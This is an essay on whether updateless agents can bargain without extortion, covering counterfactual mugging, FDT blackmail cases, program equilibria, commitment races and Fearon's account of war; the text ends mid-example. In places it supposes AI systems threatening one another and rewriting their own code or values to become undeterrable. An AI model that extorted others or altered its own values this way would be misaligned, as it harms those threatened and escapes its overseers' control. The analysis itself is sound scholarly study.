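# Can updateless agents bargain without extortion?

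## What extortion is, and what an updateless agent does differently

Extortion means demanding something by threatening an act that would harm the target and that the threatener would not otherwise want to perform. Kidnappers demanding ransom are one example, and states also extort one another. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is relevant because a threat is worth making only if the target's way of choosing makes it likely to give in. Some decision theorists conclude that advanced AI systems would hardly ever extort one another. They argue that such a system would settle its policy in advance, meaning a complete rule for what to do in every situation it might face. This policy would include refusing threats, and other systems would have no reason to make threats they expected it to refuse.

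The idea comes mostly from the circle around LessWrong, a forum that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. *A Common-Sense Case for Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying* outlines the usual reasoning: systems far more intelligent than people would adopt better reasoning procedures and coordinate through them, and could also establish trust by inspecting each other's code. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes several such claims. Its author also expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only that the decision-theoretic arguments for this are weak and overconfident.

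### Extortion, trade and the baseline

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, starts with an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
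|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no demand | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Payment leaves Alice $1,500 and Bob $9,000 better off than in the last row, where the button is pressed. A seller and a buyer haggling over a van could face the same numbers, if a sale at the price under discussion would gain the seller $1,500 and the buyer $9,000. But compared with the first row, where Alice never made a demand, payment gains Alice $1,000 and costs Bob $1,000, whereas the van sale still leaves both parties better off.

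We therefore can't distinguish extortion from trade just by the payoffs of making a deal or failing to make one. We also need a baseline, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls the default option and acknowledges is vague. One candidate is what each party would have done if it had simply been pursuing its own interests. Trade makes both parties better off than the baseline. An extortionist threatens to make the target worse off than the baseline, usually by doing something that gains the extortionist nothing or even harms it.

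People can disagree about where the baseline lies. Some laws punish bystanders who fail to help someone in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past if there were no such law, so relative to that baseline the state is extorting his help with the threat of a fine. But the average person gains from the law, and it can also be seen as a trade in which everyone agrees to help others in return for protection. Suppose that a bystander loses 100 by helping, a victim gains 100,000 from being rescued, nobody would help without the law, and each person is equally likely to be the victim or the bystander. Before anyone knows which they will be, the law is worth 0.5 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 49,950 to each person. An egoist who already knows he is the bystander measures from that later point, and for him the law is a loss of 100.

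An agent that aims to refuse extortion and accept trade needs a baseline for telling them apart. If the other party uses a different baseline, each can sincerely regard the other as the extortionist.

### Counterfactual mugging

The egoist on the riverbank judges the law by what he now knows, but someone who judges it before the accident gets a different answer. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) presents an influential puzzle based on this difference. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. To rule out other common reasons for paying, Nesov stipulates that the agent will never meet Omega again, so it has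 no reputation to protect, and that the coin is deterministic, so there are no other branches of a quantum universe in which heads came up.

| Policy | Value before the toss | Value once tails is known | Value once heads is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = +4,950 | −100 | +10,000 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose physical effects are best, given what one now knows. An agent that follows CDT refuses to pay, because it knows that the coin fell tails and that handing over $100 would have no effect except the loss of the money.

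An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that looked best from its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything about its particular situation. It pays because, from the prior, the expected value was $4,950 for paying and zero for refusing. It knows how the coin fell when it pays, so it knows it will lose $100 and never receive the $10,000.

As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, a CDT agent refuses to pay Omega after the coin lands tails, but would have seen the value of agreeing if somebody had asked it beforehand. The puzzle arises because the agent has no chance to commit in advance. With enough warning, it could have bound itself to pay. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to give Omega the $100. The agent would then pay Omega for ordinary causal reasons, since losing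 $100 is better than losing $1,000.

The case for paying depends on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being as honest as Omega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth 10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Other commenters answered that someone who has met Omega has good reason to think Omegas more common than No-megas. That seems right, but it means the agent updates on meeting Omega before judging its policies and doesn't update on the coin. The instruction to follow the best policy from the prior leaves open which observations the agent should update on first.

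### What Wei Dai changed

UDT goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) posted on LessWrong in August, five months after the puzzle. The post, which did not yet use the name UDT, describes a decision algorithm S that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. If S returns Y on X, every program that calls S on X receives Y, including a predictor's simulation, and so does every program that runs a different but logically equivalent algorithm. S should therefore consider all the programs it cares about, including the physical universe, work out how they would run under each possible output, and return the output with the highest expected utility. This way of counting consequences defines the logical decision theories, the family to which UDT belongs. In these theories, an agent chooses as if it were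 setting the output of every copy or prediction of its reasoning.

The other novelty is that Dai's algorithm never updates its probabilities on what it observes, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent that sees tails sets the probability of heads to zero and rescales the rest. Dai writes out counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with a balance of 100 (his version swaps heads and tails, and the figures here swap them back). If S pays on tails, the balance ends at 0 after tails and at 10,100 after heads, for an average of 5,050. If S refuses, the balance ends at 100 either way, so paying is better by 4,950 on average, as before.

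Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect for this to work. Paying costs 100 in one branch and can gain 10,000 in the other, so it is worth doing if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. The agent must also be able to tell how the prediction depends on its output, which is a harder requirement. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He lists reasoning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has) as an open problem.

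This first version chose an output for the one input it had received. In a follow-up of February 2010 Dai had the agent choose its whole policy at once. The change matters when several copies need to act differently. Suppose that two copies, labelled 1 and 2, win a prize only if one answers A and the other answers B. A copy that considers its own answer in isolation has no grounds for preferring either letter. A copy that first settles on the rule "1 answers A, 2 answers B", and only then looks at its label, gets the prize. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure formally. Before receiving any input, the agent computes for every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs

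EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over the possible histories *E* of the programs it cares about, *U*(*E*) is the utility of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent gives that history if it implements *f*. It picks the mapping *f*\* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns *f*\*(X) and needs no further calculation. The agent can still respond to what it learns, since *f*\* may prescribe different acts for different inputs, but what it learns never reopens the choice of *f*\*.

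Choosing a policy this way is very close to having made a promise. The agent does what it would have committed to doing if it had foreseen the situation, but it needs no contract. A comment under Dai's post describes the same behaviour with a lookup table, where the agent does whatever its creator, given unlimited time, would have entered for the current input. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the whole family of theories as cooperating with one's past self, and says this framing gives the same recommendations but makes them sound less strange.

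Critics reply that getting better outcomes doesn't prove that an agent chose rationally. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of one member of the family, uses a puzzle with two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds a million dollars if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking only the second. The critic considers taking both the rational choice, even though nearly everyone who takes only the second box leaves with a million dollars and most of those who take both leave with $1,000.

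A forecast about AI systems depends more on which kind of agent will exist than on which kind counts as "rational", and the considerations conflict. According to LessWrong, an AI system whose later choices go against its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* answers that a CDT agent can commit itself wherever commitment helps without giving up CDT elsewhere, and adds that some reinforcement learning algorithms evidently produce CDT-like behaviour in problems of this type. The success of updateless agents in puzzles about Omega is therefore not enough reason to assume that capable systems will be updateless.

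### Choosing, committing and being in contact

Discussions of extortion among AI systems often fail to distinguish between how an agent chooses, what it does to commit itself, and whether it has any contact with the other party.

An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from its prior. It can do this while negotiating face to face with another party or alone in front of Omega, because updatelessness describes how the agent reasons and implies nothing about the channel between the parties.

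An agent makes a causal commitment at a particular time, for example by signing a contract, depositing money with a third party or rewriting its own code. From then on, it will either act differently or face a penalty for not doing so. CDT agents have good reason to make such commitments when they expect to benefit, but they must make them early enough. If a commitment is meant to influence another party, that party must also be able to verify it.

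Acausal bargaining means reaching an agreement by reasoning about or predicting the other party, with no signal or physical effect passing between the two. A CDT agent has no basis for bargaining this way, because nothing it does can affect the other party. But two AI systems in neighbouring data centres can send messages and inspect each other, and whatever they achieve by those means is not evidence for acausal bargaining.

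The confusion leads people to expect too much goodwill. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who belongs to this school, complains in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people mistakenly imagine agents with logical decision theories as friendly towards one another. Such an agent cooperates when its policy of cooperating benefits it, and the theory does not make it care about others. Sharing a theory also does not guarantee that agents' decisions are linked. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* observes that two agents may both aspire to UDT but model the same problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other and approximate the ideal in different ways. In that case, one agent's choice to be fair does not determine what the other will do.

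### Programs that read each other

Inspecting code can lead agents to cooperate without updateless reasoning. The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two CDT agents with only those two options get 1 each.

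Now each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A classic program, due to McAfee, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. A program equilibrium is a stable outcome like this one among agents that act through programs able to read one another's code.

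One player's choice of program causally affects what the other program reads, and therefore what it does. So a CDT agent can submit McAfee's program for ordinary causal reasons, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* stresses. The program is brittle because a stray space in one copy makes both sides defect. Sturdier programs either cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate, or simulate the other program and respond to the result.

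Mutual transparency of this kind solves problems in which the parties want the same outcome and lack only a way to trust each other. Bargaining is harder because the parties want different outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit a program with the rule "if the codes match, Bob pays $1,000 and Alice leaves the button alone; if they do not, Bob pays nothing and Alice presses". Bob cannot gain by switching to another program, since he would lose everything. Alice cannot gain either, since without Bob's payment she would have at most $10,000 instead of $11,000. Extortion is therefore a program equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for both to submit matching programs that make no demand and no payment, provided that Alice's program leaves the button alone whatever Bob submits. Being able to read each other's code does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and *Factors of extortion scenarios*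 finds no obvious solution even for agents that can simulate each other perfectly.

### Best in prospect and best in hindsight

Very intelligent agents may still fight, even though fighting wastes resources and some settlement would have left all of them better off. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that people who expect such agents to find the settlement are confusing two standards. A strategy is best in hindsight (*ex post*) if it left the agent better off than the alternatives would have. It is best in prospect (*ex ante*) if it was the best choice given the agent's uncertainty when it chose. Paying Omega after tails is a harmless example of a strategy that is best in prospect but not in hindsight, and a strategy that leads to conflict can be a harmful example.

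The uncertainty can come from private information, as when one side claims to be strong and the other cannot check whether it is bluffing. It can also come from commitment, because an agent that waits to learn the other's demand before fixing its own loses the chance to influence that demand. Each may therefore prefer to commit before it knows what the other will demand, which is how a commitment race begins.

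Suppose that Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and that she believes four out of five people in Bob's position pay. Her threat then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500 = $700, and it would be worth making at any chance of payment above one in three. Bob has also fixed his policy. He believes that agents who pay receive such a threat half the time and that agents who refuse receive one only 2 per cent of the time. He therefore expects a policy of paying to cost 0.5 × 1,000 = $500 on average and a policy of refusing to cost 0.02 × 10,000 = $200, so he refuses. Both have calculated correctly. When they meet, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000, although both would have preferred either a payment of $1,000 or no threat at all. If Alice had been able to read Bob's policy before she bound herself, she would have seen that the threat could only cost her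 money.

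## One threatener and one target: the argument for never paying

Alice and Bob ended up in a fight because each fixed a policy without knowing the other's. The argument for never paying instead assumes that the threatener knows the target's policy. In a smaller game, the threatener can demand 3 units from the target and threaten to do something that would leave the target 10 units worse off and the threatener 1 unit worse off.

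| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | 3 | −3 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −1 | −10 |

Suppose the threat has arrived and the target is certain that refusing will bring the harm. A CDT target pays because it would lose 3 by paying and 10 by refusing. Anyone who knows that the target chooses this way can expect to gain 3 by threatening it.

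After a refusal, the threatener loses 1 by carrying out its threat and nothing by dropping it. A CDT threatener that can't bind itself will drop it, so *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that targets could simply ignore its threats. The target in this game can be certain that the threat will be carried out because the game assumes that the threatener has made a commitment, for instance by setting up a device that does the harm automatically, or that it follows a policy of carrying out its threats.

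An updateless target compares policies before any threat arrives. If its policy is to pay, the threatener foresees a gain of 3 and makes the threat, and the target ends up with −3. If its policy is to refuse, the threatener foresees a loss of 1 and stays away, and the target ends up with 0. So the target chooses to refuse. Refusing would lose it 10 if a threat were made, but the policy prevents the threat. If a threat arrives anyway, the target still refuses, although paying would leave it 7 units better off. It refuses for the same reason that it pays Omega after tails.

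Never paying works only if the threatener can predict the target's policy and threatens only when it expects payment. Most of the dispute is about how often real threateners would meet both conditions.

### Blackmail in the functional decision theory papers

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which presents the logical decision theory of that name (FDT). They use a dilemma called "Mechanical Blackmail", taken from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A threatener has information that incriminates both her and the target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that publishes the information unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts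 that the target will pay.

A CDT target that receives her letter pays $1,000 to save $1,000,000. So does a target that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT target considers what would follow from each answer its decision procedure could give on reading the letter. If the answer were "pay", the threatener would almost certainly have sent the letter, and the target would lose $1,000. If it were "refuse", she would almost certainly never have sent it. The target therefore refuses even after receiving the letter.

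The threatener's predictions don't have to be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the target still refuses. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which the target should pay instead, but this looks like a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

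In the small game, refusing remains better at far higher error rates. If the threatener mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*, a refuser loses 10*e* on average and a payer loses 3, so refusing is better as long as *e* is below 0.3. If she also fails to recognize payers with probability *e*, a payer's average loss drops to 3 × (1 − *e*), and the limit falls to about 0.23. In both games the limit depends on the size of the demand relative to the harm. Refusal is hardest to justify when the demand is very small and the threatened harm is enormous, as in Mechanical Blackmail, where the harm is a thousand times the demand.

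Mechanical Blackmail is real extortion, since the threatener wouldn't want to publish if she weren't demanding money. But she doesn't choose her own policy. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that she leaves refusers alone, so the target only has to find the best reply to that rule. They say in a footnote that they would rather have the agent choose a whole policy than a single act, but they set this aside because the difference seems to matter only in dilemmas with several agents. Extortion between two agents that reason about each other is such a dilemma, so the difference could matter there.

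The other well-known blackmail case in this literature involves no extortion. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call it "XOR Blackmail", because "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to her, but only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

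An EDT agent pays, because recipients who pay turn out to have sound houses. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying does nothing about termites. If *p* is the chance of termites, a refuser loses 1,000,000 × *p* on average. A payer loses that much too, plus $1,000 whenever her house is sound, since that is when the letter reaches her. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 in every case, which slightly overstates her loss but leaves the verdict unchanged.)

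XOR Blackmail is a prediction problem with a misleading name, because the letter-writer neither does any harm nor threatens any. The same is true of its forerunner in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the agent is a stock-trading AI that sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal costing it $150 million. In Death in Damascus, the puzzle that gives Levinstein and Soares's paper its title, Death predicts which city a man will be in and meets him there. Death makes no demand, and no payment would help the man. XOR Blackmail counts against EDT, but CDT agents also refuse to pay, so it doesn't show that updateless reasoning protects anyone from threats.

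Even in cases of real extortion, some philosophers think refusing is a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz calls it insane to refuse. He thinks it is irrelevant that the victim would probably not have been blackmailed if he were the kind of person who refuses, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better. Refusers do better only if we also count the threats they never receive, and Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count those too.

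He also points out that a target can deter threats without any new decision theory. A vengeful CDT agent will refuse to pay if it gets enough satisfaction from hurting the threatener. In the small game, that satisfaction would have to be worth more than 7 units to make refusing better than the −3 it gets by paying. A threatener who knows this won't threaten it, just as it wouldn't threaten an updateless target. So even if advanced systems did turn out to resist threats, the reason might be their values rather than their decision theory.

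### When only some targets refuse

If the threatener can't tell targets apart and knows only that a share *q* of them pay, a threat earns it 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 on average. Threats are therefore profitable when *q* is above one quarter.

If 60 per cent of targets refuse, *q* is 0.4 and each threat earns 0.6 on average, so the threatener threatens everyone. Payers lose 3 each and refusers lose 10 each, so refusers do worse even though they have the better policy. If 80 per cent refuse, each threat loses 0.2 on average and the threats stop. The payers are then safe too, although they did nothing to deter the threats.

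This makes refusal a public good. One target in a large population hardly changes *q*, so in the 60 per cent case it would be better off paying. The logical decision theories offer a partial remedy when the targets' decisions are linked. *Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of ten agents who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will vote. Targets with linked decisions could likewise refuse together. But if they make up 60 per cent of the population and everyone else pays, refusing together leaves *q* at 0.4 and each member loses 10. Their best joint policy is to pay unless they make up more than three quarters of the population.

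Threateners usually know something about the particular target, but this may not protect refusers when most targets pay. Suppose a test tells payers from refusers with 90 per cent accuracy. If 40 per cent of targets pay, someone who looks like a refuser has only a 7 per cent chance of being a payer, and the threatener leaves him alone. If 80 per cent pay, that chance rises to 31 per cent, which is above the break-even point of one quarter, so threatening him is still profitable. The test would have to be more than about 92 per cent accurate to protect refusers in that population.

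The threatener must also base its prediction on how the target actually decides. Levinstein and Soares discuss a predictor who goes by eye colour, because 99 per cent of blue-eyed people make a certain choice. The prediction is usually right, but a blue-eyed FDT agent ignores it when choosing because it doesn't depend on how she reasons. An extortionist might similarly assume that a company will pay because most companies in its industry do. The company's policy of refusing doesn't affect that assumption unless the extortionist learns of the policy and believes it, which is one reason to announce it publicly.

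The one-quarter threshold comes from the payoffs. If a threatener gains *g* from payment and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, the threat is worth making only if the chance of payment is above *c*/(*g* + *c*). In Mechanical Blackmail this is about 99.9 per cent, so the threatener has to be almost certain that her target will pay. If a threatener loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat, almost any chance of payment is enough.

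### Threateners who ignore the target's policy

So far every threatener has cared whether it would get paid. Suppose instead that a share *r* of threateners are unresponsive, meaning that they make their threat and carry it out whatever the target's policy is. The rest threaten only targets they expect to pay.

A target that pays is threatened by both kinds of threatener and loses 3, while one that refuses is threatened only by the unresponsive kind and loses 10*r* on average. Refusing is therefore best only if *r* is below 0.3. At *r* = 0.1, the target loses an average of 1 by refusing, but at *r* = 0.5 it loses 5, so an updateless target will adopt a policy of paying.

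So following the best policy from the prior doesn't always mean refusing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* makes the same point with a simpler case. One player proposes a division of $100, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. If the proposer is a bot that offers 5 per cent without any thought, and nobody designed it to exploit the other player, an updateless player should accept, because rejecting wouldn't have changed the offer.

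A low *r* also makes small demands worth paying. At *r* = 0.1, the target refuses a demand of 3 but would pay 0.9, since it loses 1 on average by refusing. The argument then limits how much a threatener can extract but doesn't reduce it to zero. However, the target can lose more than the sum demanded by paying, because paying encourages others. If paying 0.9 led to one further payment of the same size, the target would lose 1.8 in total, so it would refuse again. A target may also refuse only some of the time, with a probability chosen to make threats unprofitable, so that it doesn't always suffer the harm.

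The more serious difficulty is that threateners can influence *r*. An unresponsive threatener loses 1 whenever it meets a refuser, so being unresponsive is a bad idea while targets refuse. But once targets believe that *r* is above 0.3, they pay, and every threatener collects 3. Refusing only below that threshold therefore gives threateners a reason to push targets over it. A threatener facing a single target has to make that target at least 30 per cent confident that it would threaten regardless. It could hand the decision to a machine, throw away its means of predicting the target, or change its own values so that it enjoys carrying out threats.

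Defenders of refusal answer that the target should ask how many threateners would be unresponsive *if its policy were to refuse*. Suppose that 20 per cent of threateners are stubborn by nature, and that another 15 per cent made themselves stubborn because they foresaw that targets would pay. If we count both groups, *r* is 0.35 and the target loses 3.5 by refusing. But the second group would not have made themselves stubborn if they had foreseen refusal. If the target's policy is to refuse, *r* is therefore only 0.2 and the target loses 2, which is less than the 3 it would lose by paying. An updateless target refuses for this reason even when it can see that a particular threatener has already made itself stubborn.

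I think this answer is right about threateners who predict the target before they change themselves. It doesn't stop a threatener who changes first and never predicts the target, and an updateless threatener might do that.

### The symmetry objection

A threatener can use the same reasoning as the target and choose its policy from its prior. If targets give in to threateners they can't deter, a threatener does best by being impossible to deter. The table below gives each side a firm policy, which ignores what the other side does, and a flexible policy, which depends on it. The threatener's payoff is listed first.

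| | Target refuses every threat (firm) | Target pays only threateners it cannot deter (flexible) |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens only those who will pay (flexible) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener threatens regardless (firm) | −1, −10 | 3, −3 |

If the target is firm and the threatener is flexible, the threatener makes no threat. If the threatener is firm and the target is flexible, the target pays. In both cases, neither agent would gain by changing its policy alone. Each agent wants to be the firm one, but if both are firm, they get the worst outcome in the table. Two updateless agents risk this outcome when each tries to commit first.

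For either threatener policy in the table, the flexible target does at least as well as the firm one. Being firm therefore benefits the target only if it causes, or logically determines, the threatener's choice to be flexible. The threatener can hope for the same influence over the target. Calling both agents updateless doesn't tell us which of them gets its way, so anyone who expects refusal to win has to identify some difference between threatening and refusing.

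One candidate is which party predicts the other. The early LessWrong discussions of blackmail, to which Stuart Armstrong contributed a series of posts around 2010, include a story about a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess.

Revealing the affair would cost the blackmailer and his target 100 each, and he demands 10 for his silence. He compares his possible tactics, assuming that she will know which one he has chosen and treat it as fixed. Keeping quiet whatever she does brings him 0, revealing the affair whatever she does costs him 100, and revealing it only if she doesn't pay brings him 10. So he makes the threat, and she pays.

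The countess loses because she takes his tactic as given while he works out how she will respond to it. If she fixed a policy of refusing and he took that as given, he would gain nothing by threatening her. Better prediction can therefore be a disadvantage. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make a commitment that the other party will see and have to respect. An AI system that predicts people perfectly but is opaque to them would see a human target's commitment to refuse, and could not show the human any commitment of its own. It would also see a human threatener's commitment to carry out a threat. The advantage goes to whichever side the other can predict, whether that is the threatener or the target.

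A firm threatener loses something whenever a target refuses, while a threatener that leaves people alone loses nothing. Defenders of refusal can cite this loss, but in the small game it is only 1. Threatening regardless is worthwhile if the chance that the target is flexible exceeds one quarter. The target has much more at stake, and refusing is worthwhile for it only if doing so deters more than 70 per cent of the threateners who would otherwise threaten it. With these payoffs, the threatener needs much weaker evidence than the target does to justify being firm.

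Other payoffs would favour the target. If the threatener also lost 10 by carrying out the threat, it would need a 77 per cent chance that the target is flexible. Targets can increase this loss by preparing to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500 and him $11,000 instead of $10,000. The chance of payment she needs rises from 33 to 71 per cent, while the share of unresponsive threateners at which Bob should start paying falls only from 10 to 9 per cent. Retaliation is a good deterrent here, but it makes the outcome worse for both if deterrence fails.

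Refusing to pay may have an advantage because it amounts to doing nothing. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's view that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless some other agent is willing to accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms. Nobody who wants money threatens a rock, because a rock can't hand any over. He argues that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats.

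A critic can make the same argument for the threatener. A device that threatens everyone and carries out every threat would collect 3 from each flexible target, and by Yudkowsky's standard a threatener should do at least as well as the device. Defenders can reply that a population of rocks is peaceful, whereas in a population of devices that threaten each other and never pay, both sides lose 11 from each pair of mutual threats. That is a good reason for everyone to prefer a world of rocks, but a weaker reason for a particular threatener to become one if it expects to meet flexible targets.

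The appeal to doing nothing also requires the parties to agree on a baseline, which Armstrong's *extortion and trade negotiations* calls the default. The small game counts as extortion if the default is that nobody makes a demand. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* adds a harder case, in which one party to a deal threatens to wreck it and hurt the other. He considers extortion much more powerful than this kind of threat, although the two sound alike, and attributes the difference to the default.

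But people can argue about what the default is, and have an interest in doing so. Armstrong gives the example of a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them to the couple for a high price. This looks like plain blackmail. If the couple happened to be in the background of another picture, he could say he is suppressing a legitimate photograph as a favour and charging a fee for it. If he then starts to spend his time wherever affairs are likely, it is hard to say when the fee became extortion.

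The same dispute can arise in the small game. If the threatener believes the target owes it 3 units, and the target believes it owes nothing, each can follow a policy of never yielding to extortion, and the target will still lose 10 and the threatener 1. A shared baseline could break the symmetry between the agents, but updateless reasoning doesn't supply one.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions one argument that applies directly to the threatener. An updateless agent might judge its policy as if it were equally likely to become a threatener or a target. If other agents' decisions are linked to its own, then by choosing to extort it also chooses that others will extort it. When every target pays, the threatener's gain of 3 cancels the target's loss of 3, so the policy is worth nothing on average. If targets refuse with probability *x*, the policy loses 5.5*x* on average. Refraining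 from extortion is then the better policy, even for an agent that later turns out to be the threatener.

This requires the agent to reason from a prior in which it doesn't know how powerful it will be, and to believe that other agents' choices are correlated with its own. A system that has known from the start that it will usually be the stronger party has less reason to refrain from extortion. If it expects to be the threatener in 80 per cent of encounters and the target otherwise, a world in which everyone extorts and every target pays is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 units to it per encounter.

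## Extortion and war among humans

Two firm agents in the small game end up with the outcome that is worst for both, and states do much the same when they go to war. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or power the war produces, and skip the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents rational leaders from doing so. We can use the causes he identified to check what updateless choice would change.

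### The bargaining range

Suppose that states A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. War is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the total that the two sides lose by fighting.

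A state's expected gain from fighting doesn't by itself explain a war. If state A holds only 0.3 of the territory, war would improve its position, but state B would rather hand over another 0.3 than fight. A's threat to attack isn't extortion here, because A would want to attack even if it couldn't make demands. If A holds 0.6 and demands 0.09 more, the threat is extortion, because war would leave A with only 0.5. B would still do slightly better by giving in if it believed the threat.

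The range exists as long as the prize can be divided and leaders don't enjoy gambling with their states (Fearon mentions Hitler as a possible exception). Fearon leaves out leaders who reason badly and those who collect the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, though he thinks the second kind matters a great deal in practice.

### Private information

States can miss the range because they disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chances at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.65, A wants at least 0.5 and B wants at least 0.55, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to information that only one side has. But both could gain by sharing that information, so we need to explain why they don't.

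Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians turned down repeated offers of compromise because they thought Japan would have to settle for less. Japan couldn't correct them because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

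States can also agree about who would win and still fight. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B will give in to a demand for just under 0.7 in either case, but to a demand for just under 0.9 only if its costs are high. If A thinks high costs are 60 per cent likely, the larger demand is worth about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to it. That is more than 0.7, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. B can't remove the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so whatever they were.

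In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilizing its army. Fearon points out that many such actions convince others because they create a real risk of war.

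### Promises that a state cannot keep

States with no secrets from each other may still fight if one of them can't be trusted to keep a bargain. Suppose that A and B dispute a territory, and that A would win a war over it with probability 0.5 this year and 0.8 in any later year. Control of the territory is worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so permanent control is worth 10. A war lowers each side's payoff by 1.

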